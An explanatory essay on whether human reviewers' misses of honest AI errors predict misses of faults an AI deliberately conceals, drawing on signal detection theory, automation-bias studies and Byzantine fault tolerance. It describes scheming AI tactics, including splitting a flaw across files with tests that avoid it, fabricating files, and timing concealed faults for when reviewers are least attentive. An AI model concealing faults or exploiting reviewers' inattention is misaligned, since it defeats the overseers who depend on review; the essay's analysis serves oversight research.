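# Whether inattentive review and deliberate AI concealment lie on one difficulty scale

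## What are the two failures, and what argument connects them?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor, check, approve or override what an AI system does. For example, doctors sign letters that a language model drafted, and engineers approve code from AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task without a person directing each one. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

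The safeguard fails when the person approves something faulty. Two invented cases show how differently that can happen.

A hospital doctor has thirty letters to sign before her shift ends. An AI system drafted them from her notes, and one gives a patient's daily dose of a blood thinner as 50 mg instead of the 5 mg in the notes. The figure is in plain view in the second paragraph, but she only glances at the patient's name and signs.

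A security engineer spends an afternoon reviewing a login system that an AI agent wrote. He reads every line and runs the tests. The agent has split a flaw across two files so that each half looks ordinary, and has written tests that never run the two halves together. He finds nothing wrong and approves the code.

The wrong dose is an honest error, a fault in AI output that nobody, including the AI, is trying to hide. The doctor's review was inattentive because she approved the letter without an examination that could have revealed the fault. Fatigue, time pressure or trust in the machine can cause this. The login flaw is deliberate concealment, in which someone or something has placed or presented a fault so that the reviewer will not find it. A single approval can involve both, since inattentive review is about the reviewer's conduct and concealment is about the fault. If the engineer had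 only skimmed the code, he would have missed a hidden flaw for the same reason the doctor missed the wrong dose.

### The argument from the easier case

People who know how often the first kind of failure happens tend to draw a conclusion about the second. Written out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. Reviewers often approve AI output that contains honest errors, although nobody tried to hide them.
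2. Finding a deliberately concealed fault is a harder version of the task of finding an honest error. *(This is the premise at issue.)*
3. People who often fail at a task fail at least as often at a harder version of it.
4. So reviewers will miss deliberately concealed faults at least as often as they miss honest errors.

This is an a fortiori argument (Latin for "from the stronger"): if reviewers fail at the easier task, they will fail at the harder one. The four steps are a reconstruction. Several writers supply parts of the argument, mostly the first step, without setting out the whole.

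The case for step 1 predates language models. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine can do, the less practised and informed its operator is when they have to step in. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues extend her point to AI agents, whose users approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to agents, cites Bainbridge alongside Green, who argued in 2022 that human-oversight policies for government algorithms work in practice as rubber stamps.

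Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the U.S. Digital Service, makes a similar extension in Military Times. His precedent is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. It halted with obscure error messages so often that operators got used to pressing a key to proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day, and kept pressing it when the malfunction was real. Six overdose accidents followed, three of them fatal. Dickerson expects the same from AI in defence systems, "not a new class of failure but a familiar one, accelerated". The Therac-25's software had many faults but did not deliberately conceal them, and Dickerson makes no claim about systems that do.

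Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people who had come to rely on an AI system's direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) argues that two human biases are likely to play a part in scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI where expert human judgment is unreliable or hard to obtain. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it warrants, and confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Both operate whether or not the AI is concealing anything.

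The "often" in step 1 should also be read modestly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds the research mixed and points to operators who did catch automated systems' errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Aviation also offers some hope, since pilots now train on the ways automation can fail and sometimes fly by hand to keep their skills, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

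Concealment is discussed in two places. One is a short passage in which Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can hide their own failures, for instance by fabricating files, and that an agent could confine its misbehaviour to what it predicts an overseer is unlikely to inspect. This is a causal claim that inattention gives a concealing system somewhere to hide things, which would be true even if the two failures had no common measure of difficulty.

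*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the a fortiori argument. It responds to a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use) that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, because this would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation. The reviewers answer with two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012 an erroneous code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Ordinary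 controls failed in both cases, even though no one at either company was hiding anything. The reviewers infer that a misaligned AI would not need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm either.

The inference is sound but limited. An AI trying to do damage could submit an ordinary-looking bug that would get through if nobody read it closely, and past accidents are direct evidence of its chances. But two accidents show only that such a bug can get through, not how often. They also don't show how well a reviewer who reads closely, like the engineer, would do against a flaw designed to survive close reading.

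DeepMind had reasoned the other way. It argued in its safety case that oversight of human employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging the company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. Barrett and colleagues regard this as an intuitive analogy unsupported by case studies, and they point out that AI systems work faster than employees and produce more than people can realistically review. They have a point about the missing evidence. Still, DeepMind starts from a person trying not to get caught, which at least resembles an AI concealing sabotage, whereas an accident does not. Barrett and colleagues also group automation bias, alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by the model's outputs together as weaknesses of human oversight, which makes it easy to pass from the doctor's failure to the engineer's without noticing.

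### What such an argument needs

Courts often use a fortiori arguments, and most of the careful work on how they work comes from legal theory. In *Arguing a fortiori*, Duarte d'Almeida (2017) starts with the everyday example of a friend who does not touch cider and so will certainly refuse whisky. The reasoning is that the friend refuses any drink at or above some point on the scale of alcohol content. Cider reaches that point and whisky ranks higher than cider, so whisky reaches it too and he will refuse it.

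If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The arguer doesn't need to know exactly where the point lies or how strong whisky is. According to Duarte d'Almeida, such arguments are useful because they settle a case that the arguer cannot assess directly. That explains much of their appeal here, since researchers have studied inattentive operators for decades, while an AI that hides its sabotage well is hard to study.

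This argument depends on a scale that people usually leave unstated, and that scale has to explain the first case. If the friend refuses cider because it is made from fruit, we can't infer that they would also refuse whisky. The doctor's case has the same weakness. She missed the wrong dose because she did not read the paragraph, even though the error was easy to see, so her failure is poor evidence about faults that are hard to see.

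If difficulty is defined as the chance that a reviewer misses the fault, honest errors and concealed faults do sit on one scale. But saying that concealed faults rank higher on it would then just assert step 4, which the argument is meant to prove. Step 2 supports the argument only if "harder" means something that can be established separately, such as how much attention or skill a reviewer needs to find the fault.

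An English insurance case that Duarte d'Almeida analyses shows how a plausible comparison can go wrong by using the wrong scale. An insurer objected to drums of gasoline in the hold of a wooden ship. Much of the evidence suggested that whatever made gasoline dangerous on an iron ship made it even more dangerous on a wooden one, since wood burns. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Younger disagreed. What mattered to the insurer was how much the gasoline added to the risk of losing the ship in a fire, and it added less on the wooden ship. An iron ship might survive a fire if it carried no gasoline, but the wooden one, with its own fuel oil and 600 tons of barrel staves on board, would be lost long before the flames reached the drums.

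Hiding a fault adds little when the reviewer isn't reading. The doctor would have signed the letter even if the AI system had hidden the wrong dose in a footnote. But the engineer was reading, so hiding the fault was decisive.

Even a sound a fortiori argument can only extend to a second situation the conclusion already reached about the first. In another case, a widow's lawyer argued that if £350,000 would have been right for her after a divorce, then £450,000 was right, a fortiori, after her husband's death. The court rejected this argument, and Duarte d'Almeida thinks it was right to do so. The argument could at best have won her the same £350,000. A larger sum would require the further premise that it matters how far past the threshold each situation lies. Step 4 is therefore worded "at least as often". The four steps cannot support the popular version, that reviewers would do still worse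 against a scheming AI.

### Measuring how well a reviewer detects faults

Comparing reviewers on the two tasks requires a measure that separates skill from caution, and signal detection theory provides one. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener could tell a faint tone from silence. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list industrial inspection, medical diagnosis and lie detection among its later uses. Researchers on AI oversight have begun to use it too, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to decisions people make with AI support.

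A reviewer has a stack of items, some faulty and some sound. The faulty items look more suspicious to the reviewer on average, but the two groups overlap, since a clumsy sentence can be correct and a fluent one wrong. The reviewer flags every item whose suspiciousness passes a level called the criterion. The hit rate is the share of faulty items flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items flagged.

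A reviewer who lowers the criterion flags more of everything, so both rates rise together. Catching more faults while raising fewer false alarms requires something else, namely that the two groups look more different to the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures that difference, and c measures where the criterion lies:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

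The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, 69% about 0.5 and 31% about −0.5. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell faulty items from sound ones at all. A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards approving, and a negative c towards flagging, although some authors drop the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses this.

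Suppose a reviewer catches 69% of faults and wrongly flags 31% of sound items. After a stern talk from a manager, the reviewer catches 84% of the faults.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 69% | 31% | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 | 0 |
| After | 84% | 50% | 1 − 0 = 1 | −0.5 |

d′ is still 1, so the reviewer is no better at telling good work from bad and is only more willing to flag work. Someone who looked only at the hit rate would mistake this for a clear improvement.

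The burden of that readiness depends on prevalence, the share of reviewed items that are faulty. If 20 of 1,000 items are faulty, the reviewer catches about 14 of them before the talk and wrongly flags about 304 sound items. After the talk, the reviewer catches about 17 and wrongly flags about 490. Somebody therefore has to check about 186 more false alarms for three more faults caught.

Mistaking a change in criterion for a loss of sensitivity, or the reverse, leads to the wrong remedy. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because their criterion changes. Remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity instead. In the 1940s, radiologists were disturbed to find that different doctors classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they set different criteria.

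The formula for d′ assumes that suspiciousness follows a bell curve in both groups and that the two curves are equally wide. If either assumption fails, d′ shifts with the criterion even though the reviewer's skill has not changed. Approve-or-flag decisions alone are not enough to test these assumptions, so reviewers have to rate their confidence.

A harder problem for the a fortiori argument is that very different reviewers can have the same d′. Somebody who signs every letter unread has hit and false-alarm rates of zero, which most researchers record as a d′ of 0. Somebody who studies every line, but faces faults disguised so well that they look exactly like sound work, flags faulty and sound work equally often and so also has a d′ of 0. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, separates these cases by making it one condition of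 success that the signs of trouble are accessible to the overseer, and another that the overseer is able to notice them. The doctor needed to look at the sign in front of her, whereas the engineer was looking but needed evidence that the code did not show.

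## What would it take for both to lie on one scale?

The doctor and the engineer both have a d′ of 0. To tell them apart, we have to score two steps of a review separately. The examination rate, a, is the probability that the reviewer really examines the faulty item. The revelation rate, d, is the probability that a real examination reveals the fault. (Unlike d′, it is a plain probability.) The chance of a catch is then

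P(catch) = a × d

This is a simplification for comparing the two failures. It treats examination as all or nothing, although people skim, and it leaves out false alarms. It also assumes, for now, that a and d vary independently.

Inattention lowers a, whereas concealment mainly lowers d. The doctor's a was close to 0 and her d was close to 1, since anyone who compared the paragraph with the notes would have seen the wrong dose. The engineer's a was close to 1 and his d was close to 0, so the product of a and d is near 0 in both cases.

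### When the ranking holds and when it reverses

In an example with invented numbers, tired reviewers examine one in five faulty items. An examination reveals nine in ten honest errors but only three in ten concealed faults. A warning about sabotage would get the reviewers to examine nine in ten items.

| Review | a | Catch rate for honest errors (d = 0.9) | Catch rate for concealed faults (d = 0.3) |
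|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 0.2 | 18% | 6% |
| Warned | 0.9 | 81% | 27% |
| Full attention | 1 | 90% | 30% |

Within each row, reviewers catch honest errors three times as often as concealed faults. If people only compared the two under the same review conditions, both would lie on one scale, with d measuring difficulty, and step 2 of the a fortiori argument would be true.

But the argument usually compares different rows. Its evidence comes from inattentive review of honest errors, where reviewers catch 18%. It then makes a prediction about an AI suspected of sabotage, but an organisation with that suspicion might well warn its reviewers, who would then catch 27% of concealed faults. Concealed faults would then be caught more often than honest errors, even though the AI hid them just as well as before.

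The reversal takes a lot of extra attention. Reviewers have to examine more than 60% of the items with concealed faults to catch more than 18% of them, because 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. In general, the ranking reverses when the warning multiplies a by more than concealment divides d, and here those factors are 4.5 and 3. If the AI could hide its faults well enough to push d below 0.18, even full attention would not reverse the ranking. Experiments are needed to find out whether real warnings raise a anywhere near this much.

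### What follows from the model

Because d cannot exceed 1, a × d cannot exceed a. Reviewers who examine 20% of faulty items will catch at most 20% of the faults, whether or not anyone hid them. Evidence of inattention therefore sets an upper limit on the catch rate for concealed faults, as long as the reviewers keep working the same way. The catch rate also cannot exceed d, so in the example, more attention cannot raise it above 30% for concealed faults.

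The pessimistic inference holds whenever concealment raises neither a nor d, because their product is then no larger than it was for honest errors. But the threat of concealment may raise a, for instance if it leads a company to add a second reviewer. The cover-up may also raise d by leaving traces of its own. For example, an agent that deletes part of a log may leave a gap that is easier to spot than the original fault. For the inference to fail, the increase in one factor must outweigh any fall in the other.

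Reviewers who catch most honest errors won't necessarily catch concealed ones. If they catch 81% of honest errors, their attention, a, must be at least 0.81, but d for concealed faults could still have any value. With a at 0.9, they would catch 27% of concealed faults if d were 0.3, and under 1% if d were 0.01.

A poor record with honest errors is also ambiguous. A catch rate of 18% could come from an a of 0.2 and a d of 0.9, as in the table, or from an a of 0.9 and a d of 0.2, if reviewers were conscientious but lacked the expertise to recognise the errors they read. In the second case, telling reviewers to pay more attention would achieve very little.

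### A concealer who picks the moment

The model so far multiplies an average examination rate by an average revelation rate. That is correct only if the two vary independently from item to item. Otherwise the average catch rate is

mean(a × d) = mean(a) × mean(d) + cov(a, d)

The covariance cov(a, d) is positive if the faults that reviewers are most likely to examine are also the easiest to recognise. This is plausible for many honest errors. A garbled paragraph, for example, attracts attention and is obviously wrong once examined. Concealment can lower both a and d, because a disguised fault neither attracts attention nor looks obviously wrong.

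A concealer can also exploit the reviewer's schedule. Suppose reviewers examine 35% of items in the morning and 5% late in the afternoon, and half the items arrive at each time. The average is still 20%. Honest errors turn up at both times, so reviewers catch 18% of them, as before. An AI system that has learned the pattern submits its concealed faults late in the afternoon, when reviewers catch only 1.5% of them (0.05 × 0.3) instead of the 6% predicted by the simple model.

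This can cancel the benefit of a warning. Suppose the warning raises the examination rate to 100% in the morning but only to 40% late in the afternoon. The average is 70%, above the 60% needed for the reversal, and the simple model predicts that reviewers will catch 21% of concealed faults. But they catch 12% of the concealed faults that arrive late in the afternoon, less than the original 18% for honest errors.

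The ceiling that matters is therefore the lowest examination rate the concealer can find and use. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that an agent might misbehave only where it expects no inspection. Reviewers can remove this advantage by choosing at random which items to read closely, provided the AI system cannot predict the choice.

### Lapses and faint signals

Psychologists who study perception have long separated a failure to attend from a failure to see. In a typical experiment, an observer looks at patterns of different contrast and reports whether a pattern was there. The psychometric function gives the probability of a positive (or correct) response for each signal strength x. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, write it as

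ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

F(x) describes the observer's perception and usually rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve as the signal gets stronger. The guess rate, γ, is how often the observer reports a signal when there is none. The lapse rate, λ, is how often the observer misses even the strongest signal, for instance because of a blink, so the rate at which the observer reports signals never rises above 1 − λ.

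If a reviewer flags an item only after finding something, γ is 0 and the formula becomes (1 − λ)F(x). This has the same form as a × d, with 1 − λ as the examination rate and F(x) as the revelation rate.

Wichmann and Hill show that ignoring lapses can badly distort a fitted curve. In their example, an observer completes six blocks of 50 trials, each at a different signal strength. In the block with the strongest signal, the observer gets every trial right until the last, then blinks, guesses and gets it wrong, so the score falls from 100% to 98%. If the researcher assumes that lapses never happen, this one error cuts the slope of the curve, which measures how sharply performance improves with signal strength, from 1.045 to 0.560. If the researcher lets the lapse rate λ vary, the slope is 1.062, almost unchanged.

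Wichmann and Hill chose an extreme case, in which the last block had a much higher signal strength than the others. But anyone who uses the doctor's unread letters to estimate how well people detect hidden faults makes the same mistake, with far more lapses in the data.

The comparison with perception has limits. Wichmann and Hill regard a lapse rate above 0.06 as a sign that something has gone wrong with the experiment, or that the observer needs "extra encouragement, or possibly replacement". An examination rate of 0.2 corresponds to a lapse rate of 0.8, far above that threshold. Contrast is also a physical quantity that a researcher can set in advance, whereas how well hidden a flaw is depends partly on what the reviewer knows. Finally, an AI that conceals flaws deliberately could wait until the reviewer is inattentive, which a pattern on a screen cannot do.

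In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley studied a task closer to office work. On each trial, participants saw four three-digit readings for a second and a half and had to judge from their average whether they were normal or a signal. One trial in five was a signal. The researchers assumed that on each trial a participant either attended and judged the numbers or lapsed and guessed. They then compared the first four minutes with the last four.

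Participants lapsed more often by the end, but they made less random error when they were attending. In the model, a fell while the skill behind d improved, in the same people doing the same task. The changes were modest and partly cancelled each other out in the observed responses, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that inattention and difficulty in seeing differ only in degree. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance*, a commentary that reanalyses data from 553 people on a different task, also treats lapses as a separate cause of declining performance, alongside changes in the criterion.

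Such studies can separate the causes because they vary the strength of the signal. An attentive participant makes most errors on borderline cases, while an inattentive one makes them equally often on easy and hard cases. Hit and false-alarm rates alone are not enough because, as Gyles and colleagues point out, they provide two numbers for a model with four unknowns: sensitivity, criterion, lapse rate and guess rate. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, likewise object to the habit of calling every decline in detection a failure of attention. A hospital that knows only how many wrong doses its doctors caught can't tell whether the doctors weren't reading or couldn't recognise the errors.

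### What planted faults measure

An organisation can estimate a by planting known faults among the items its reviewers receive. Suppose a hospital adds 50 letters with a dose ten times too high, and the doctors catch 10 of them. Almost anyone who examined such a letter would see the error, so d is close to 1 and the catch rate of 20% is a good estimate of a.

Obvious faults are the right tool for measuring inattention. According to the website of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting psychometric functions, data with few or no trials near the top of the curve contain almost no information about the lapse rate. If the hospital planted only moderately subtle errors and the doctors caught half, it could not tell whether they had read every letter and recognised half the errors, or had read half the letters and recognised every error in those.

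For the same reason, a team's score on obvious plants predicts little about how many well-hidden faults it would catch. Obvious plants test only whether somebody looked, so two teams might each catch 95% of them while one catches 60% of well-hidden faults and the other catches 5%.

To estimate d for hidden faults, the organisation has to plant hidden faults too. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the obvious faults and 12% of the hidden ones in the same batch. Dividing 12 by 60 gives a revelation rate of about 20%, so even with perfect attention they would miss four in five of the hidden faults. The calculation assumes that reviewers were equally likely to examine both sorts of item. It also applies only to the ways of hiding a fault that the tester thought of, and an AI system may find others. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also read more closely than usual, which would make the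 estimate of a too high.

### Accessible signs and noticed signs

The split between d and a resembles one in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which presents a framework for human oversight. The framework separates "information availability", whether signs are accessible, from "information detection", whether the overseer notices them. Availability is lower when signs are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. Detection is lower when the overseer has a poor interface or too little time, attention, motivation or training. The framework's third condition is "information interpretation", or correctly judging what the signs mean. Monitoring needs all three, so a high score on one can't make up for a complete failure on another, and the same is true of d and a.

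The framework divides failures differently from the a × d model, though. An attentive reviewer without the right training fails at detection in the framework, but has a high a and a low d in the model. Availability and interpretation both belong to d. The framework's finer division is useful for cases like the engineer's. A flaw that an agent has split across two files is a scattered sign, so a tool that displays the two halves together might help him. If he had seen both halves together but believed a misleading comment that explained them away, he would have failed at interpretation, and the tool would have made no difference.

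The framework lists spotting malicious manipulation among an overseer's tasks, alongside detecting inaccurate outputs. But its account of availability doesn't distinguish a sign that is missing because nobody thought to record it from one that an AI system has hidden. The overseer can't see the sign during review in either case, but the difference matters afterward. If a company starts recording the missing information, the honest errors it reveals will become easier to find, but a concealing system might move its faults to somewhere the company still doesn't record.

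### The best case for a single scale

In distributed computing, where groups of computers have to work together even when some of them fail, accident and malice lie on one scale. In a crash fault, a computer stops. In a Byzantine fault, it may do anything, including sending contradictory messages to the others. *A Survey of Fault-Tolerance and Fault-Recovery Techniques in Parallel Systems* notes that the Byzantine model covers both random failures and attacks by a hacker.

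The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In the paper, generals camped around a city have to agree on a plan by messenger, but some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". With ordinary messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total.

Three generals therefore can't cope with even one traitor. Suppose a lieutenant receives an order to attack, and the other lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either the commander sent two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which.

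A Byzantine fault includes a crash, because a component that may behave arbitrarily may also stop. *Fault and Byzantine Tolerant Self-stabilizing Mobile Robots Gathering* (2016) notes that a robot under an adversary's control can choose to stop moving, so the Byzantine model is a strict generalisation of the crash model. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) observes that a protocol that tolerates a given number of Byzantine faults therefore also tolerates that number of crashes.

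*Assessing Security and Performances of Consensus algorithms for Permissioned Blockchains* (2018) describes a classification by Cristian and colleagues that includes classes between crashes and Byzantine failures. Crashes are a subclass of failures to respond, which are a subclass of timing failures, which are a subclass of Byzantine failures. Because the classes are nested, engineers can compare protocols by the largest class each one tolerates.

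Crash faults are a special case of Byzantine faults, so a protocol that can't tolerate three crashes can't tolerate three Byzantine faults either. Pessimists want to make the same argument about human review, that if it can't cope with accidents, it can't cope with malice.

Human review has part of this property. As in Barrett and colleagues' argument from accidents, an AI system that wants to cause harm could submit an ordinary bug. If every honest error is among its options and the review conditions stay the same, its best option is at least as hard to catch as an honest error. So if a review process cannot guarantee that it will stop honest errors, it also cannot guarantee that it will stop an AI that is free to imitate them.

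It doesn't support a conclusion about catch rates in general. A protocol tolerates Byzantine faults only if it works whatever the faulty computers do, whereas a catch rate is an average over the faults that actually occur. A real AI system may not find its best option, and may hide a fault so clumsily that reviewers catch it more easily than a subtle honest error. Its options may also be narrower than the traitor's, since it needs a fault that serves its purpose. For example, an AI system trying to let an intruder into a login system can't do so with a typing error in a patient's letter.

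Reviewers also differ from protocols in how they respond to a threat. Lamport and colleagues assume that a loyal general always follows the algorithm, whoever the traitors are and whatever they do. A human reviewer may skim when expecting a routine error and read every line when expecting sabotage. The inclusion therefore holds only within a row of the table, where a is fixed.

Even among computers, protection against malicious faults also covers accidental ones, but the reverse does not always hold. *Decentralized Validation for Non-malicious Arbitrary Fault Tolerance in Paxos* (2020) explains that designers can extend a crash-tolerant system to tolerate arbitrary accidental faults without necessarily tolerating malicious ones. They have a reason to stop there, because full Byzantine protection reduces performance more.

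Lamport and colleagues encounter the same difference when they design signatures to prove who sent a message. In one scheme, a computer signs a message by multiplying it, written as a number, by a secret number K and keeping the remainder after dividing by a large number P. A computer that malfunctions at random and doesn't have K in its memory has a 1 in P chance of producing a valid signature, or about one in four billion if P is 2³².

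But the other computers check the signature with the inverse of K, which undoes the multiplication, and anyone who has the inverse can easily work out K. A computer under malicious control could therefore forge any number of signatures. Lamport and colleagues write that designing a signature to withstand a "malicious intelligence" becomes a cryptography problem. The computers check every message, so a is 1 against both accident and malice, but d falls from almost 1 against accident to 0 against malice.

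## Why do reviewers miss honest errors?

The doctor missed the wrong dose because she was rushing through thirty letters, but other reviewers might have missed it for other reasons. A colleague with plenty of time might have stopped checking because the system's letters had been right for months. Someone at the end of a night shift might have looked at every line while thinking about the drive home. A new doctor who did not have the notes and had never prescribed the drug might have read "50 mg" with full attention and seen nothing wrong.

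Inattention is not the only reason reviewers miss honest errors. The new doctor examined the dose but could not recognise the error, so the revelation rate, d, was low. The other three never really examined the dose, so their examination rate, a, was low.

| Cause | Factor it lowers | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| No time to look | a | Fewer items, or longer for each |
| Trust in a system that is usually right | a | A reason to check, such as responsibility for the result |
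| Attention that declines over a long watch | a | Breaks and shorter shifts |
| Lack of the knowledge needed to see the fault | d | Training, reference material or a more expert reviewer |

Giving reviewers more time, fewer cases or better incentives is both a remedy and a way to test why they miss errors. If they then catch many more, they were not examining the items properly before. If they catch no more, the errors were probably hard for them to see. This test does not account for the possibility that a reviewer may notice something suspicious but approve the item anyway because the criterion for flagging is too strict.

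### Time, trust and long watches

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to fail to act because the system did not prompt them (errors of omission). According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, automation bias is more likely when people have a high workload, a complex task or little time, and when they trust the system. Various measures reduce it, but none removes it reliably.

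Reviewers lack time partly because checking costs money. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business imagines an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. The bank would have done better preparing the documents by hand. A company that bought the agent to save money therefore has a reason to allow less time than a full check takes.

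The same article reports a survey of 230 U.S. bank professionals, in which 34% named automation bias as the human factor that most endangers their AI safety measures, making it the most common answer. But the survey measures what bankers worry about, not how many errors their reviewers miss.

Attention also declines over a long watch, as it did in the number-monitoring study by Gyles and colleagues. However, the classic experiments on this decline used signals that appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on.

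A doctor who daydreams for two seconds while reading can reread the line, but a guard watching a monitor may miss an intruder for good. The decline in attention should therefore matter most when people watch an AI agent work in real time. It should matter less when they review a finished document, unless they are too tired to notice that they need to reread it.

### Professionals who followed wrong answers

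An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how strongly a machine's suggestion can influence trained people. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting mammogram findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the product was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

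| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms, so the radiologists had many chances to discover that the system was unreliable.

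The figures don't cleanly measure trust, the obvious explanation. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have rated all the mammograms in the middle column correctly, so those scores don't show how many the radiologists could have rated correctly without help. The effect of experience is also ambiguous. Very experienced radiologists may have relied less on the suggestion (a higher a) or been better at recognising that it was wrong (a higher d). To separate these two explanations, the experiment would have had to vary the time, workload or incentives, as well as whether the suggestion was right.

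*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms from which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting. They did not accept it in the other three-quarters, so most of these errors were probably recognisable to a clinician who studied the trace. Those who accepted the diagnosis may not have studied the trace, or may have studied it and been unable to tell that the diagnosis was wrong.

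*Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that, in mammography without AI, 24% to 36% of missed targets are due to radiologists not searching the part of the image that contained them. The remaining misses, about two-thirds to three-quarters, must have other causes. Some may still be due to inattention, since a radiologist can look at a spot while thinking about something else. But at least some are probably cancers that an attentive expert could not recognise.

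### When faults are rare

Most of what an AI system produces may be sound, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures somewhat like baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

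*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports those miss rates from a similar experiment. Twenty young adults looked for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. The experiment added a key that let half of them reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Missed without the key | Missed with the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
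| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making any corrections, participants who had a key to undo their answers missed 27% of the rarest tools, about as many as participants without the key. Those with the key had evidently noticed many of these tools but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. Letting them undo hasty answers removed most of the effect.

Hasty answers can't explain every case. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per picture on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that the same mechanism caused radiologists' misses, and cited a large study that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy.

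Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe later did find an effect among expert readers of mammograms. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30% of a set of cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common. This is close to the test that the inference about AI review needs, because the faults were identical in both conditions. At least 18 of the 30 percentage points therefore had nothing to do with how visible the cancers were. The most likely cause is the rarity of cancer in the clinic, although other differences between the two settings may have contributed.

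### Reluctance to flag, or a wandering mind?

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 1% to 30% of the images contained a target with searches in which about half did. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting a target became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity, d′, did not clearly change.

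Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in the criterion, so the estimate of 1.8 may be too high. The shift did not differ reliably between novices and professionals, or between tasks with and without a time limit. This is some evidence against the view that reviewers miss rare faults mainly because they are rushed or untrained.

The a × d model has no separate term for the criterion. A reviewer may examine a faulty line of code, find it slightly odd and still approve it. In the model this miss looks like a low d, even though neither better hiding nor a lack of knowledge caused it.

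Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had people search for a T among Ls, with a T present on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. The final analysis covered 60 participants.

People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The experiment relied on people's own reports of mind wandering, and the questions may have brought their attention back to the task. Dewis and colleagues also did not control when people's minds wandered, so something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

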